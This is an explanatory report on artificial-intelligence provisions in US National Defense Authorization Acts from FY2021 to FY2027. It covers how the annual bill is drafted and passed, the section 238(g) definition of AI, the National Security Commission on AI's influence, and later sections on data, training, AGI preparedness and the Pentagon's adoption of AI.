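# Frontier and General AI Provisions in US National Defense Authorization Acts, FY2021 to FY2027

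## What is a defense authorization act, and how does language on AI get into it?

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law in which the US Congress sets defense policy and authorizes spending for the Department of Defense (which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War), the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons programs and related activities. Each act is numbered by fiscal year (FY), the government's budget year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September, so the act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 is the FY2026 act. Congress has also used these acts to make law on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the AI provisions in the FY2021 act came from recommendations by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in section 1051 of the FY2019 act. In the FY2026 act, Congress told the Department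 of Defense to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that usually means AI able to match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks.

Most of the AI legislation Congress has enacted since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has been part of the annual defense bill, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the FY2026 act alone.

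### Authorizing money and providing it

A defense authorization act sets policy and authorizes appropriations, but it does not provide budget authority, the legal power to commit federal money, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process. That power comes from a separate appropriations act, which is worded differently. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft defense bill for FY2027 uses the phrase "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury" and then lists exact amounts, starting with $56,052,343,000 for Army personnel.

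The NDAA has dollar figures too. The FY2025 act authorized $883.7 billion in its tables, but those figures guide the appropriators and do not bind them. Appropriators often follow the NDAA anyway. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of that same spending bill, describes a 3.6 percent military pay raise as "consistent with" the Senate's NDAA bill.

Congress can therefore order the Pentagon to set up a new AI body without funding it. Section 1535 of the FY2026 act created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior officials who must plan for advanced AI and AGI. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, so the department must draw both from its existing resources. Authorizing a specific sum doesn't provide the money either. The COINS Act, a law on American investment in sensitive foreign technology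 that Congress passed as part of the FY2026 act, authorizes $150 million a year for two years, but the Treasury cannot spend it until an appropriations act provides it.

### Why unrelated bills travel with it

Congress has enacted a defense authorization for 65 fiscal years in a row, through FY2026. Few other bills are as likely to pass, so members try to attach proposals that might never get a vote of their own. A companion *Defense Primer* by the Congressional Research Service (2025), on how to read the act, describes the usual layout: Division A covers the Department of Defense, B military construction, C the Department of Energy's weapons work, and D the funding tables. Bills from other committees are often added as further divisions. Division F of the FY2026 act is the yearly Intelligence Authorization Act, as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany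 the Intelligence Authorization Act* records. The defense act therefore includes rules on the intelligence agencies' AI systems.

Congress added other policies to NDAAs before it added language on AI, and still does. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Nunn-Lugar program, which became one of the main American efforts against nuclear proliferation, began as a proposed amendment to an NDAA, and the FY2019 act effectively barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. In July 2026 the House arranged to send the Senate a voter-eligibility bill as part of its FY2027 NDAA.

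When a member's amendment touches another committee's field, the House Armed Services Committee typically requires the member to bring a letter in which the other committee's chair waives the right to review it. A proposal on export controls or commercial AI may therefore need the consent of a chair who has no other part in the defense bill.

### One provision, from mark to signature

Ideas for the bill can reach the two Armed Services Committees, one in each chamber, from members or from the administration, which often sends legislative proposals with its budget request. *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate*, a March 2026 list from With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, includes two early submissions on AGI. One would add an assessment of China's progress toward AGI to the annual report on Chinese military power. The other would make the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial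 Intelligence Officer (CDAO) responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

The House committee then publishes drafts. On 11 July 2025 its chair, Mike Rogers, and its senior Democrat, Adam Smith, released seven subcommittee texts and a "chairman's mark", which covers matters that fall to no single subcommittee. The drafts are long. In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman's Mark*, the bill language starts on page 31 and the directive report language, in which the committee instructs the Pentagon without making law, starts on page 467.

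Next comes markup, the meeting at which members debate and vote on amendments. By custom the subcommittees hold their own markups first, but in 2025 and 2026 the House subcommittees released texts without voting on them, and the full committee did the markup in one sitting. To save time, the committee groups amendments into packages and votes on each package "en bloc". The House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2025) includes both changes to law, such as an authority for the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital to make equity investments, and report language, such as a request for a briefing on electronic warfare. The committee approved the whole bill by 55 votes to 2 on 15 July 2025. The Senate committee had finished six days earlier with a vote of 26 to 1. It held its full markup behind closed doors, so the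 public can read the Senate's text but not the debate over it.

Under a "structured rule", members may offer only the amendments on a list when a bill reaches the House floor. The House Rules Committee (2025) recommended such a rule for the FY2026 bill by 9 votes to 4. The Senate usually works by unanimous consent, and when consent fails it needs the votes of three-fifths of its members, typically 60, to end debate. The House passed its bill on 10 September 2025 and the Senate passed a different one on 9 October.

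By then, section 235 of the House bill and section 1626 of the Senate bill each contained a forerunner of the Steering Committee. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that says it helped shape both sections, reports that the final provision took content from each. Negotiators left out a definition of AGI that an earlier version had contained, and they placed the merged text in section 1535. Such renumbering is routine and makes a provision hard to trace by number alone.

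Congress traditionally settles the differences in a formal conference committee, but it did not set one up for FY2022, FY2023, FY2025 or FY2026. For FY2026, leaders of the two committees negotiated a compromise text and wrote it as a House amendment to S. 1071, a bill on another subject that the Senate had already passed. DefenseScoop (2025), a trade news site, reported on the text's release that it included the Steering Committee, to be set up by 1 April 2026 and co-chaired by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The accompanying explanatory statement covers what the negotiators kept and, in its traditional form, also lists the provisions they did not adopt. The House agreed to the text on 10 December, the Senate agreed without changes on 17 December, and the President signed it the next day.

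### The calendar

The process is supposed to start in early February and end before 1 October. Congress has run well behind that schedule in both of the latest rounds, according to the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) and *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

| Step | Usual time | FY2026 act | FY2027 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | First Monday in February | 2 May 2025 | 3 April 2026 |
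| Senate committee vote | From late April or May | 9 July 2025 (26–1) | 10 June 2026 (18–9) |
| House committee vote | From late April or May | 15 July 2025 (55–2) | 4 June 2026 (44–12) |
| House passage | No fixed time | 10 September 2025 (231–196) | 22 July 2026 (216–212) |
| Senate passage | No fixed time | 9 October 2025 (77–20) | None; a vote to take up the bill failed on 14 July 2026 (50–46) |
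| Compromise text | Before 1 October | 8 December 2025 | Not public by 3 December 2026 |
| Signature | On average 45 days after 1 October | 18 December 2025 (78 days after) | None by 3 December 2026 |

The FY2027 round has been unusually contentious. The House voted down its first rule for debating the bill, 198 to 224, and adopted a second by three votes, with 320 amendments on the list. In November, Senator Tim Kaine told reporters that the NDAA and the defense spending bill would "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step on a shell bill on 3 December 2026. The bill would carry a stopgap funding measure and possibly the NDAA and the farm bill. Government funding runs out on 11 December, and the parties were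 still arguing over whether to cut off money for the war with Iran. If Thune's plan holds and includes the NDAA, the NDAA will be attached to another bill, which is unusual.

The annual calendar limits how quickly a new idea about AI can become law. A member who misses the spring drafting season can still try a floor amendment in the summer or autumn, but after that has to hope the negotiators add the idea or wait a year. Deadlines in the act then add more delay. The House committee voted on its FY2026 bill in July 2025, and the Steering Committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, eighteen months later. Basumallik and colleagues see a similar problem in section 1533 of the same act, which gives the department until January 2028 to assess its main AI systems, while developers release new frontier models (the most capable of their time) several times a year. They concede that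 Congress also sometimes sets deadlines that no agency can meet.

Because the bill is annual, Congress can add each year to what it did before. It did this with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In the FY2024 act, Congress required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The FY2025 act added annual reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons, and the FY2026 act required written notice within 30 days whenever the department waives the directive.

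### The kinds of provision

Provisions on AI vary considerably in force. The most direct kind is a mandate with a deadline. Section 1533 of the FY2026 act, for example, requires the department to complete a standard framework for assessing its AI models by 1 June 2027. Congress can also create a committee or office, and it may attach a sunset, a date on which the body and its duties end. The Steering Committee created by section 1535 has a sunset of 31 December 2027.

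Definitions determine which systems a requirement covers. Section 1533 requires assessment of "major" AI systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year in the department. The definition excludes systems used only for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems might be open to only a few people and so go unassessed.

A prohibition forbids something. Section 1532, for example, bars the department from using AI models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek or from companies linked to its funder. An authority permits an official to act. The COINS Act gave the Treasury clear legal power to modify its existing rules on American investment in Chinese AI. A pilot program tries an idea on a small scale first, as in section 350, which has the Army, Navy and Air Force each test AI for the maintenance of ground vehicles. Studies and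 briefings only require the department to inform Congress. Section 1534 required its task force on AI "sandboxes" (isolated computing environments where staff can experiment) to brief the defense committees by 1 August 2026.

Two kinds of provision do not order anyone to do anything. A statement of policy declares what US policy is. Officials may cite it, but it sets no task or deadline. A sense of Congress is weaker and only expresses a formal opinion. Committee documents often use similar language. *Artificial Intelligence Provisions*, by K&L Gates, quotes the July 2025 chairman's mark, in which the House committee was "aware of the rapidly changing capabilities of [AI]" and recognized its potential for the department. If both chambers had enacted a sentence like that as a section of the bill, it would have been a sense of Congress. It has less standing in a committee's own document, though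 the Pentagon generally treats a committee's explicit directions as orders.

One text can combine several of these. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina filed a 17-page amendment to the House's FY2027 bill, Harrigan (2026), *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It would set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the CDAO, define AGI, grant a hiring authority, and require a first report within 180 days and annual reports after that.

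Nearly all of these examples bind the government, not the companies that build AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* classifies the Steering Committee provision as binding the government. The provisions affect developers mostly through contracts. Section 1513, for example, requires the department to write security standards for AI systems and impose them on its contractors.

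### What counts as AI: section 238(g)

For any of this Congress needs a working definition of artificial intelligence, and there was no agreed one to borrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) found that almost all academic studies in the field acknowledge as much. In section 238(g) of the FY2019 act, which became law on 13 August 2018, Congress got around the difficulty by listing five descriptions. The wording is in Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019) and Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, and in paraphrase it runs:

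1. A system that works without much human supervision in conditions that change and cannot be foreseen, or one that learns from experience and gets better as it meets more data. The first half covers autonomy by whatever method, and the second covers machine learning even where a person checks every output.
2. A system, in software, hardware or another form, that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action. The test here is the task, so speech recognition and machine translation qualify.
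3. A system designed to think or act like a human, including cognitive architectures and neural networks. Since it names neural networks, it takes in the large language models behind today's chatbots.
4. A set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task. This reaches methods as well as finished products.
5. A system designed to act rationally, including a software agent or a robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting. This is the part that most plainly fits AI agents.

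The parts overlap, and a system needs to meet only one of them. That breadth helps explain why a definition from 2018 still works and why later acts keep referring to it. The definition also has no threshold of size, generality or capability, so an email filter that learns from its mistakes and the newest frontier model both meet the first part. To single out the most advanced systems, Congress has to add other terms and either define them or leave the Pentagon to interpret them.

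Drafters can add to the old definition without changing it. Harrigan's amendment would keep all five parts word for word and put a separate definition of AGI after them. But it would also insert a new subsection on reports before the definition, which would change 238(g) to 238(h), and it doesn't update the laws that cite the definition as 238(g).

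## What did the FY2021 act take from the National Security Commission on AI?

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in section 1051 of the FY2019 act. Representative Elise Stefanik of New York had introduced a bill for such a body on 20 March 2018. The independent, temporary commission was to recommend ways to advance AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" for national security and defense. According to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* (March 2021), the subjects Congress assigned included American competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, data standards and the future evolution of AI. In a notice inviting public comment, NSCAI quoted another item that let the commissioners consider any other matter they thought relevant to the common defense.

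Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. Other members included Safra Catz of Oracle; Andrew Jassy of Amazon; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Andrew Moore of Google; Mignon Clyburn, who had spent nine years on the Federal Communications Commission; and José-Marie Griffiths, a university president. Four companies that sell cloud computing had an executive on a commission that would urge the government to spend more on AI. But the commission did much of its work in public, holding five open plenary sessions and posting more than 700 pages of drafts for comment.

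### From the commission to the bills

The commission's final report was not due until March 2021, too late for the FY2021 act. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told a House subcommittee that the commissioners had therefore arranged with the two Armed Services Committees to make recommendations throughout 2020. An interim report of November 2019 had offered only preliminary judgments. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), issued in March, was far more specific. For many proposals, the commissioners separated what the executive branch could do on its own from what Congress should enact. They often proposed using the FY2021 NDAA to enact the legislation, and they attached draft text.

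James Langevin of Rhode Island chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee that handled emerging technology, and Stefanik was its senior Republican. Together they sponsored 11 amendments that came from the commission's March memo, most of them on hiring and training. Both gave that figure at a hearing on 17 September 2020, the transcript of which was published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021).

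Timing helps explain why the House package drew on the first memo. The House Armed Services Committee's report on its bill, *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020), is dated 9 July, and the commission's second memo is dated 22 July. In the second memo, NSCAI (2020) described the larger changes it had in mind as "the work of a generation". The memo included two of the commission's biggest ideas, a national academy to train technologists for the civil service and a reserve corps of civilians who would work for the government 38 days a year.

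By the September hearing, the commissioners had made more than 80 recommendations, and in their testimony they matched some of them to numbered sections of the House and Senate bills. They supported the House provisions on the Pentagon's AI office, ethical procurement and a national research resource. They objected to the House version of a steering committee on emerging technology because the committee had no members from the intelligence agencies. In October, Defense One (2020) reported that Schmidt had described a targeted effort that year to get the recommendations into the NDAA.

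Members of the subcommittee questioned whether legislation was the right tool. Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania pointed out that the Secretary of Defense already had the power to move the AI office up the hierarchy and had not used it. Work answered that the department was happy with how the office was developing under its chief information officer, but that the sooner the change came, the better. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a former Pentagon official, was more skeptical. She said that Congress always has such commissions, but that the department's structure and incentives make it hard for it to absorb new technology. Work replied that transformation on this scale needed a strong push from the top.

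The commission also had to look beyond the defense committees, because much of what it wanted concerned civilian agencies, over which the Armed Services Committees have little say. In a written answer after the hearing, Work named the Armed Services, intelligence and commerce committees as the commission's official overseers and listed about a dozen others that members or staff had approached, including Appropriations and the House science committee.

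House and Senate negotiators published the compromise text on 3 December 2020. President Trump vetoed it on 23 December over issues unrelated to AI, chiefly the legal protection of internet platforms and the renaming of military bases. The House voted to override the veto on 28 December and the Senate followed on 1 January 2021, making the bill Public Law 116-283. *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*, a Congressional Research Service report (Towell 2021), records the enactment over the veto.

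### How many recommendations became law?

The trade press has put the number of NSCAI recommendations adopted in the FY2021 act at 17, but that figure is hard to confirm. In the preface to its final report, the commission wrote only that Congress had adopted "a number of our recommendations" in the act. The closest thing to an official count is the 11 that Langevin and Stefanik mentioned, but that figure refers to one memo and the House bill, not the enacted law.

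Counts of this kind are imprecise even when published. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a sister body on which Langevin sat, also began as a provision in an NDAA. On 3 December 2020 it announced that 26 of its recommendations were in the FY2021 act (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2020). Five days later the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, counted 25 of the commission's 52 legislative recommendations in the act (FDD, 2020).

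The number of NSCAI recommendations counted as adopted depends on at least three choices. The first is whether to count report language. The commission wanted a three-star officer to keep running the Pentagon's AI office, and the Senate committee addressed this in its report but not in its bill. The second is whether to count recommendations that Congress enacted in weaker form, such as the steering committee. The third is how much credit to give the commission for ideas it shared with others. It endorsed semiconductor legislation that members of Congress had already written, and others also proposed a national research resource.

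*Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), goes through the enacted AI sections one by one. Sections 232, 235, 236, 1751 and 5106 and the semiconductor title can be matched with reasonable confidence to commission requests. These six items are a minimum, because the summary covers provisions that mention AI and would miss workforce measures written for technical staff in general, such as training for personnel officers, which made up much of the House package. A generous count could plausibly reach 17.

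### What changed at the Pentagon

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the department's central AI office, and in 2020 it reported to the chief information officer. The commission argued for separating their roles, with the information officer handling cloud computing, data strategy and the rest of the digital infrastructure while the JAIC concentrated on applications of AI. It also argued that reporting directly to the department's top leadership would give the JAIC more influence with the Army, Navy and Air Force, which run their own programs. As a precedent, the commission cited the Strategic Capabilities Office, which Congress had put back under the deputy secretary in the FY2020 act.

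The commission recommended that the JAIC director report to the Secretary, who could delegate the role to the deputy. In section 232, Congress had the director report to the deputy secretary instead. An early House draft had done the same, so this looks like a deliberate choice rather than a last-minute compromise. The practical difference is small, since the commission had expected that the Secretary might delegate. Section 232 also put more emphasis on acquiring mature AI technology than the commission's proposal did, and gave the Secretary more freedom over the JAIC's staff.

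Three other sections strengthened or monitored the office:

- Section 808 gave the director authority to acquire AI technology directly, with a limit of $75 million a year on new contracts through FY2025. For comparison, the department had requested $290 million for the JAIC in FY2021.
- Section 233 created a board of advisors from universities and companies. The Secretary appoints its members, who give independent advice, conduct long-range studies and help with guidance on AI hardware and its supply chain.
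- Section 231 added two subjects to the JAIC's twice-yearly report: its contribution to AI standards and the status of the active-duty personnel assigned to it.

The organizational changes the commission proposed in March 2020 included neither the acquisition authority nor the board, so Congress did not simply copy the memo, even on the office where it and the commission agreed most.

Section 235 covers the Defense Department's purchases of AI. The department had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the commission wanted to know whether it had the people to apply them. The commission's testimony proposed that agencies ask themselves whether they had enough ethical, legal and technical expertise, whether they used it in procurement, and whether they could bring in outside experts. Section 235 gave the Secretary 180 days to assess whether the department had the ability, resources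 and expertise to ensure that the AI it bought was "ethically and responsibly developed", and required a briefing to Congress within 30 days of the assessment.

The commission had asked for the same assessment at the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, but section 235 applied only to the Department of Defense. It required only an assessment and a report. A finding that the department lacked the expertise would not have stopped any purchase, and the section set no standard for vendors' systems.

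Section 234 also required the Secretary to find at least five uses for existing AI systems in the department's management, such as personnel, auditing and finance, and to run pilots with commercial technology. Section 1751 required a review, within 180 days, of how the department used its fast-track hiring powers for AI and software specialists. New guidance was to make the leaders of each organization more responsible for hiring results. In March, the commission had asked for a similar shift of responsibility from personnel offices to managers.

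### Two recommendations beside the enacted wording

For the steering committee and the research resource, enough of the commission's and the act's wording is available to see what Congress kept. The table's right-hand column follows Stanford HAI's summary of the act, except for the word "may", which comes from the text of a later amendment that deleted it. The document archive AGORA reproduces that amendment as *Improvements Relating to Steering Committee on Emerging Technology and National Security Threats*.

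| Point | Commission, March 2020 | Act, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee: duty | The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence's office "should establish" it, and Congress should put it in law | The Secretary of Defense "may" establish it (section 236) |
| Steering committee: leadership | "tri-chaired" by the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the principal deputy director of national intelligence | The deputy secretary and the vice chairman are members, with no seat for the intelligence director's office |
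| Steering committee: duration | Permanent enough to be "sustained through leadership transitions" | Ends on 1 October 2024 |
| Research resource: governance | A body to "establish strategic direction, make programmatic decisions, and manage the allocation of resources" | The same twelve words (section 5106) |
| Research resource: features | "resident data engineering and curation expertise", secured access, educational tools, a user portal | The same list, nearly word for word |
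| Research resource: action | A task force, then a five-year pilot with $25 million in its first year | A task force to study feasibility and propose a roadmap |

The steering committee was modeled on the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, which the Pentagon ran from 2014 to 2018 under the same three officials whom the commission wanted as chairs. Department leaders then dissolved the panel and folded its work into their new defense strategy. The commission thought this was a mistake and wanted a successor established in law so that the next leaders could not dissolve it too.

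Section 236 gave little protection of that kind. A Secretary who saw no need for the committee could decline to create it, and the authority ended in less than four years. The commissioners had also told the House in September that bridging the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies was a central goal of the idea. Section 236 did give a place to the under secretary for intelligence and security, but that official works for the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary could add other members. On all three points, then, Congress adopted the name and most of the tasks while leaving out what the commission had cared about most. (The Steering Committee in the FY2026 act, by contrast, is mandatory.)

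Congress enacted only part of the commission's proposal for a research resource. The commission was concerned that universities could no longer afford the computing power and data that modern AI research needs. It wanted a shared facility where researchers could use both, together with government data sets prepared for machine learning. Congress adopted the commission's description of the facility almost unchanged but did not enact the pilot. The commission had proposed giving the task force 180 days to produce a roadmap before a pilot began, so it clearly saw the study as a short first stage.

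The commission may not have been the only author, despite the close match in wording. NSCAI pointed to a similar proposal from 22 universities led by Stanford, and Stanford HAI claims a leading role in shaping the legislation. Stanford HAI is an interested party, since universities stood to gain from the facility. Still, both accounts can be true, and the shared wording suggests that the drafters worked from a common text.

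### Civilian AI and semiconductors

The largest block of AI law in the act was mostly not about defense. Division E, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, started as a separate House bill that members added to the NDAA. The commissioners supported it and said that they shared its priorities, but the division covers much more than their recommendations. Its main parts, again following Stanford HAI, are:

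- **Coordination (sections 5101 to 5104).** A national initiative, a White House office to run it, a committee of federal agencies with two years to write a strategic plan, and an outside advisory committee with a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement.
- **Studies (sections 5105 and 5106).** A National Academies study of AI's effect on the workforce, and the research resource task force.
- **Research (sections 5201, 5401 and 5501).** Authority for the National Science Foundation to fund a network of AI institutes, grants and fellowships, and a research program at the Department of Energy.
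- **Standards (sections 5301 and 5302).** A risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), after consultation with outside experts and the public. Section 5303 separately creates an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

The NIST framework has probably had the widest influence of these. Congress gave NIST two years to produce it and asked for standards for judging whether a system is trustworthy, examples of successful use, and common definitions of terms such as explainability, safety and privacy. NIST published the voluntary framework in January 2023.

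The commission wanted Congress to roughly double federal spending on non-defense AI research to $2 billion for FY2021. Of the new money, $450 million would go to the National Science Foundation (NSF), $300 million to the Department of Energy and $50 million to NIST. The commission argued that NSF could fund only about half of the AI proposals that its reviewers rated competitive or highly competitive. Congressional appropriators would decide whether to provide the money.

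The same was true of semiconductors. The commissioners told the House that advances in AI had depended heavily on computing power, so keeping a lead in AI meant keeping a lead in chips. About half of American companies' chips came from factories abroad. Both chambers' bills included parts of the CHIPS for America Act, and the final text became Title XCIX. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, the law allowed the Secretary of Commerce to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center and a chip manufacturing institute, and provided for a research network led by the Department of Defense. All of it was subject to appropriations, which Congress provided in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022.

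The commission had also wanted a single national strategy for microelectronics that involved the Commerce and State Departments and included export controls and investment screening. It preferred the House's version to the Senate's because the House would have set up a panel of several agencies, and it warned that a strategy led by the Pentagon alone would not be national.

### What Congress thought AI was

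In this act, Congress treated AI as a broad set of technologies in which the United States needed to stay ahead. It tried to address a shortage of specialists in government, too little research funding, an AI office too low in the hierarchy, and buyers who might not be able to judge what they were buying. China was the main reason for urgency. Section 283, reproduced in the National Academies' *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*, calls for comparing how China and the United States recruit and keep researchers in fields related to defense.

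The act's definitions and duties show little sign that Congress was also thinking about general or unusually capable systems. Section 5002 gives Division E its own definition of AI, separate from section 238(g). In paraphrase, it covers a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. Like the older definition, it has no threshold of size or ability. Stanford HAI's summary of the enacted provisions includes none that applies only to the most capable models or addresses losing control of a system. The closest are the NIST framework and the research on "safety", which Congress listed with security, bias and privacy among the things that make AI trustworthy. Section 236 is about emerging technology as a whole. When the commission proposed the committee in that section, it listed AI with 5G, quantum computing, robotics and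 biotechnology.

The state of the technology partly explains this. In March 2020 the commission estimated that the computing needed to build a leading model cost between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of dollars, far less than frontier developers spend now. Seven months later, in the opening letter of NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), Schmidt and Work wrote that steady research had become "a step function in AI capabilities". Their example was a text generator, probably OpenAI's GPT-3 of that summer, that had produced paragraphs "as if written by a human". But the report's recommendations were about research awards, technical talent, chips and alliances, and by October both chambers had already passed their bills.

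The September hearing came closest to the later debate about frontier models. Langevin asked what could be done about countries that might use AI without ethical safeguards. Schmidt said he did not know how to stop China from misusing technology it already had. For American inventions that could do serious harm, he suggested "a moment of reflection" on whether to release them broadly or keep them closer. He later said the commission had not gone further because its members had concluded that rivals would rediscover algorithms and reproduce software anyway, and that it was better to apply controls to the specialized parts of the hardware supply chain.

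## What did the FY2022 and FY2023 acts add before generative AI reached the text?

NSCAI published its final report in March 2021, in time for the FY2022 act. On 23 March, Langevin and Stefanik told an industry convention on AI and national security that they wanted to put more of the commission's work into law and that the AI workforce would again be a priority. Stefanik said they would be "integrating many of the final recommendations into this year's NDAA process", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

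The commission disbanded in the autumn, before Congress had finished the FY2022 bill. In The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), former commission spokesperson Tara Rigler counted 19 of its recommendations in the FY2021 act, two more than the trade press figure. The article also reports that the commission's recommendations were in "over 190 laws" in 2021. That can't be a count of acts of Congress, because the FY2022 act, which President Biden signed on 27 December 2021, was only the 81st public law of the Congress that convened that January.

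### A duty to answer the commission

Section 247 of the FY2022 act is where Congress used the commission's work most directly. It applied to every NSCAI recommendation about the Department of Defense. Once a year for two years, the Secretary of Defense had to tell the defense committees whether the department would carry out each one. The text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, allows three answers:

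- The department will do it. The report then had to give a timeline, a plan and any extra resources or legal powers needed.
- The recommendation is not advisable or feasible. The Secretary had to justify that view.
- The department is already doing it through other work. The Secretary had to justify that too.

The yearly briefings also had to cover the department's spending on related projects. In the FY2021 act, Congress had turned some recommendations into duties. Section 247 left the choice to the Pentagon, though refusing a recommendation took some effort. It did not let the committees overrule a refusal or require the department to publish its answers, and it stopped applying in December 2023. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022) describes the section as a response to the commission's final report, but the wording would also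 cover the commission's earlier memos.

### Measuring how far the Pentagon had adopted AI

The final report had urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Section 226 of the FY2022 act gave the Secretary 180 days, until late June 2022, to review possible uses of AI across the department and to set objectives and metrics for adopting it. These are metrics for the department, not for the AI. They cover staffing, investment and use, and section 226 has no test of whether any particular system is accurate or reliable. ETO AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 226* reproduces the five areas:

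| Area | Who had to act | What they had to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Each military department, and other bodies the Secretary chose | Gaps in software, data science and AI, and the qualifications managers and specialists need |
| Modernization | The Secretary | Spending on AI research and development, and on testing AI |
| Exercises and war games | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, with the JAIC director | How far these use AI |
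| Logistics | The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, with the JAIC director | AI in supply and maintenance systems |
| Business | The comptroller, with the JAIC director | AI in administration, including personnel, audit, real estate and health care |

The report to Congress was due 120 days after the review. The JAIC director had a role in three of the five areas, but the Pentagon folded the JAIC into the new CDAO in June 2022, the month the review was due. Congress reused the model in section 11227 of the FY2023 act, which has the same title and gives the Coast Guard two years to do a similar review.

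### Data and training

Companies and universities that want to build AI for the military often lack military data to train it on. Section 232 of the FY2022 act let the Secretary study whether the department should create repositories of unclassified data prepared for training AI and open them to public and private organizations. A report due within 270 days had to recommend whether to go ahead with a pilot. The idea came from the Advancing American AI Innovation Act, a bill by Senators Rob Portman and Jacky Rosen. In Potomac Officers Club's *Bipartisan AI Advancement Legislation Enacted Together With FY 2022 NDAA*, Portman described the enacted version as a pilot program that establishes "AI data libraries". Stanford HAI described it as more tentative, since the department first had to decide whether a pilot was a good idea.

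A year later Congress made the repositories mandatory. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023* (2022), section 212 of the FY2023 act required the Secretary to establish them, give "appropriate" organizations access so that they could develop AI for the department to buy, and brief the committees by 1 July 2023. Most of section 212 updates officials' titles, as ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 212* (2022) shows, because earlier laws had given duties to the JAIC director, a post that no longer existed.

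Section 228 of the FY2022 act required the department to set up courses on emerging technologies for senior officers and civilian executives within two years, and to make them mandatory for all generals, admirals and senior civilian executives within five. The courses were to cover the technologies and their possible military and business uses. Section 1118 told the Office of Personnel Management to create or update job categories for software development, software engineering, data science and data management. The list does not include AI, although people in those categories would do much of the work on it.

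Two further sections dealt with tools for building AI. Section 227 changed the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared development platform, so that parts of the department could contract more easily with commercial AI companies. Section 1531 set up a working group from at least ten Pentagon offices to plan the computing infrastructure for developing and testing AI.

### The Advancing American AI Act

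The longest AI text in the FY2023 act, the Advancing American AI Act, is mostly about civilian agencies. The act, which is easy to confuse with Portman and Rosen's bill, is in Division G, on homeland security, and its operative sections are 7224 to 7227. Tech Policy Press's *December 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* identifies it as a modified version of S. 1353, a Senate bill from 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* counts at least 75 bills in the 2021–2022 Congress that focused on AI or contained AI provisions, six of which became law.

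Most of the duties fall on the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The full text is in ETO AGORA's *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022).

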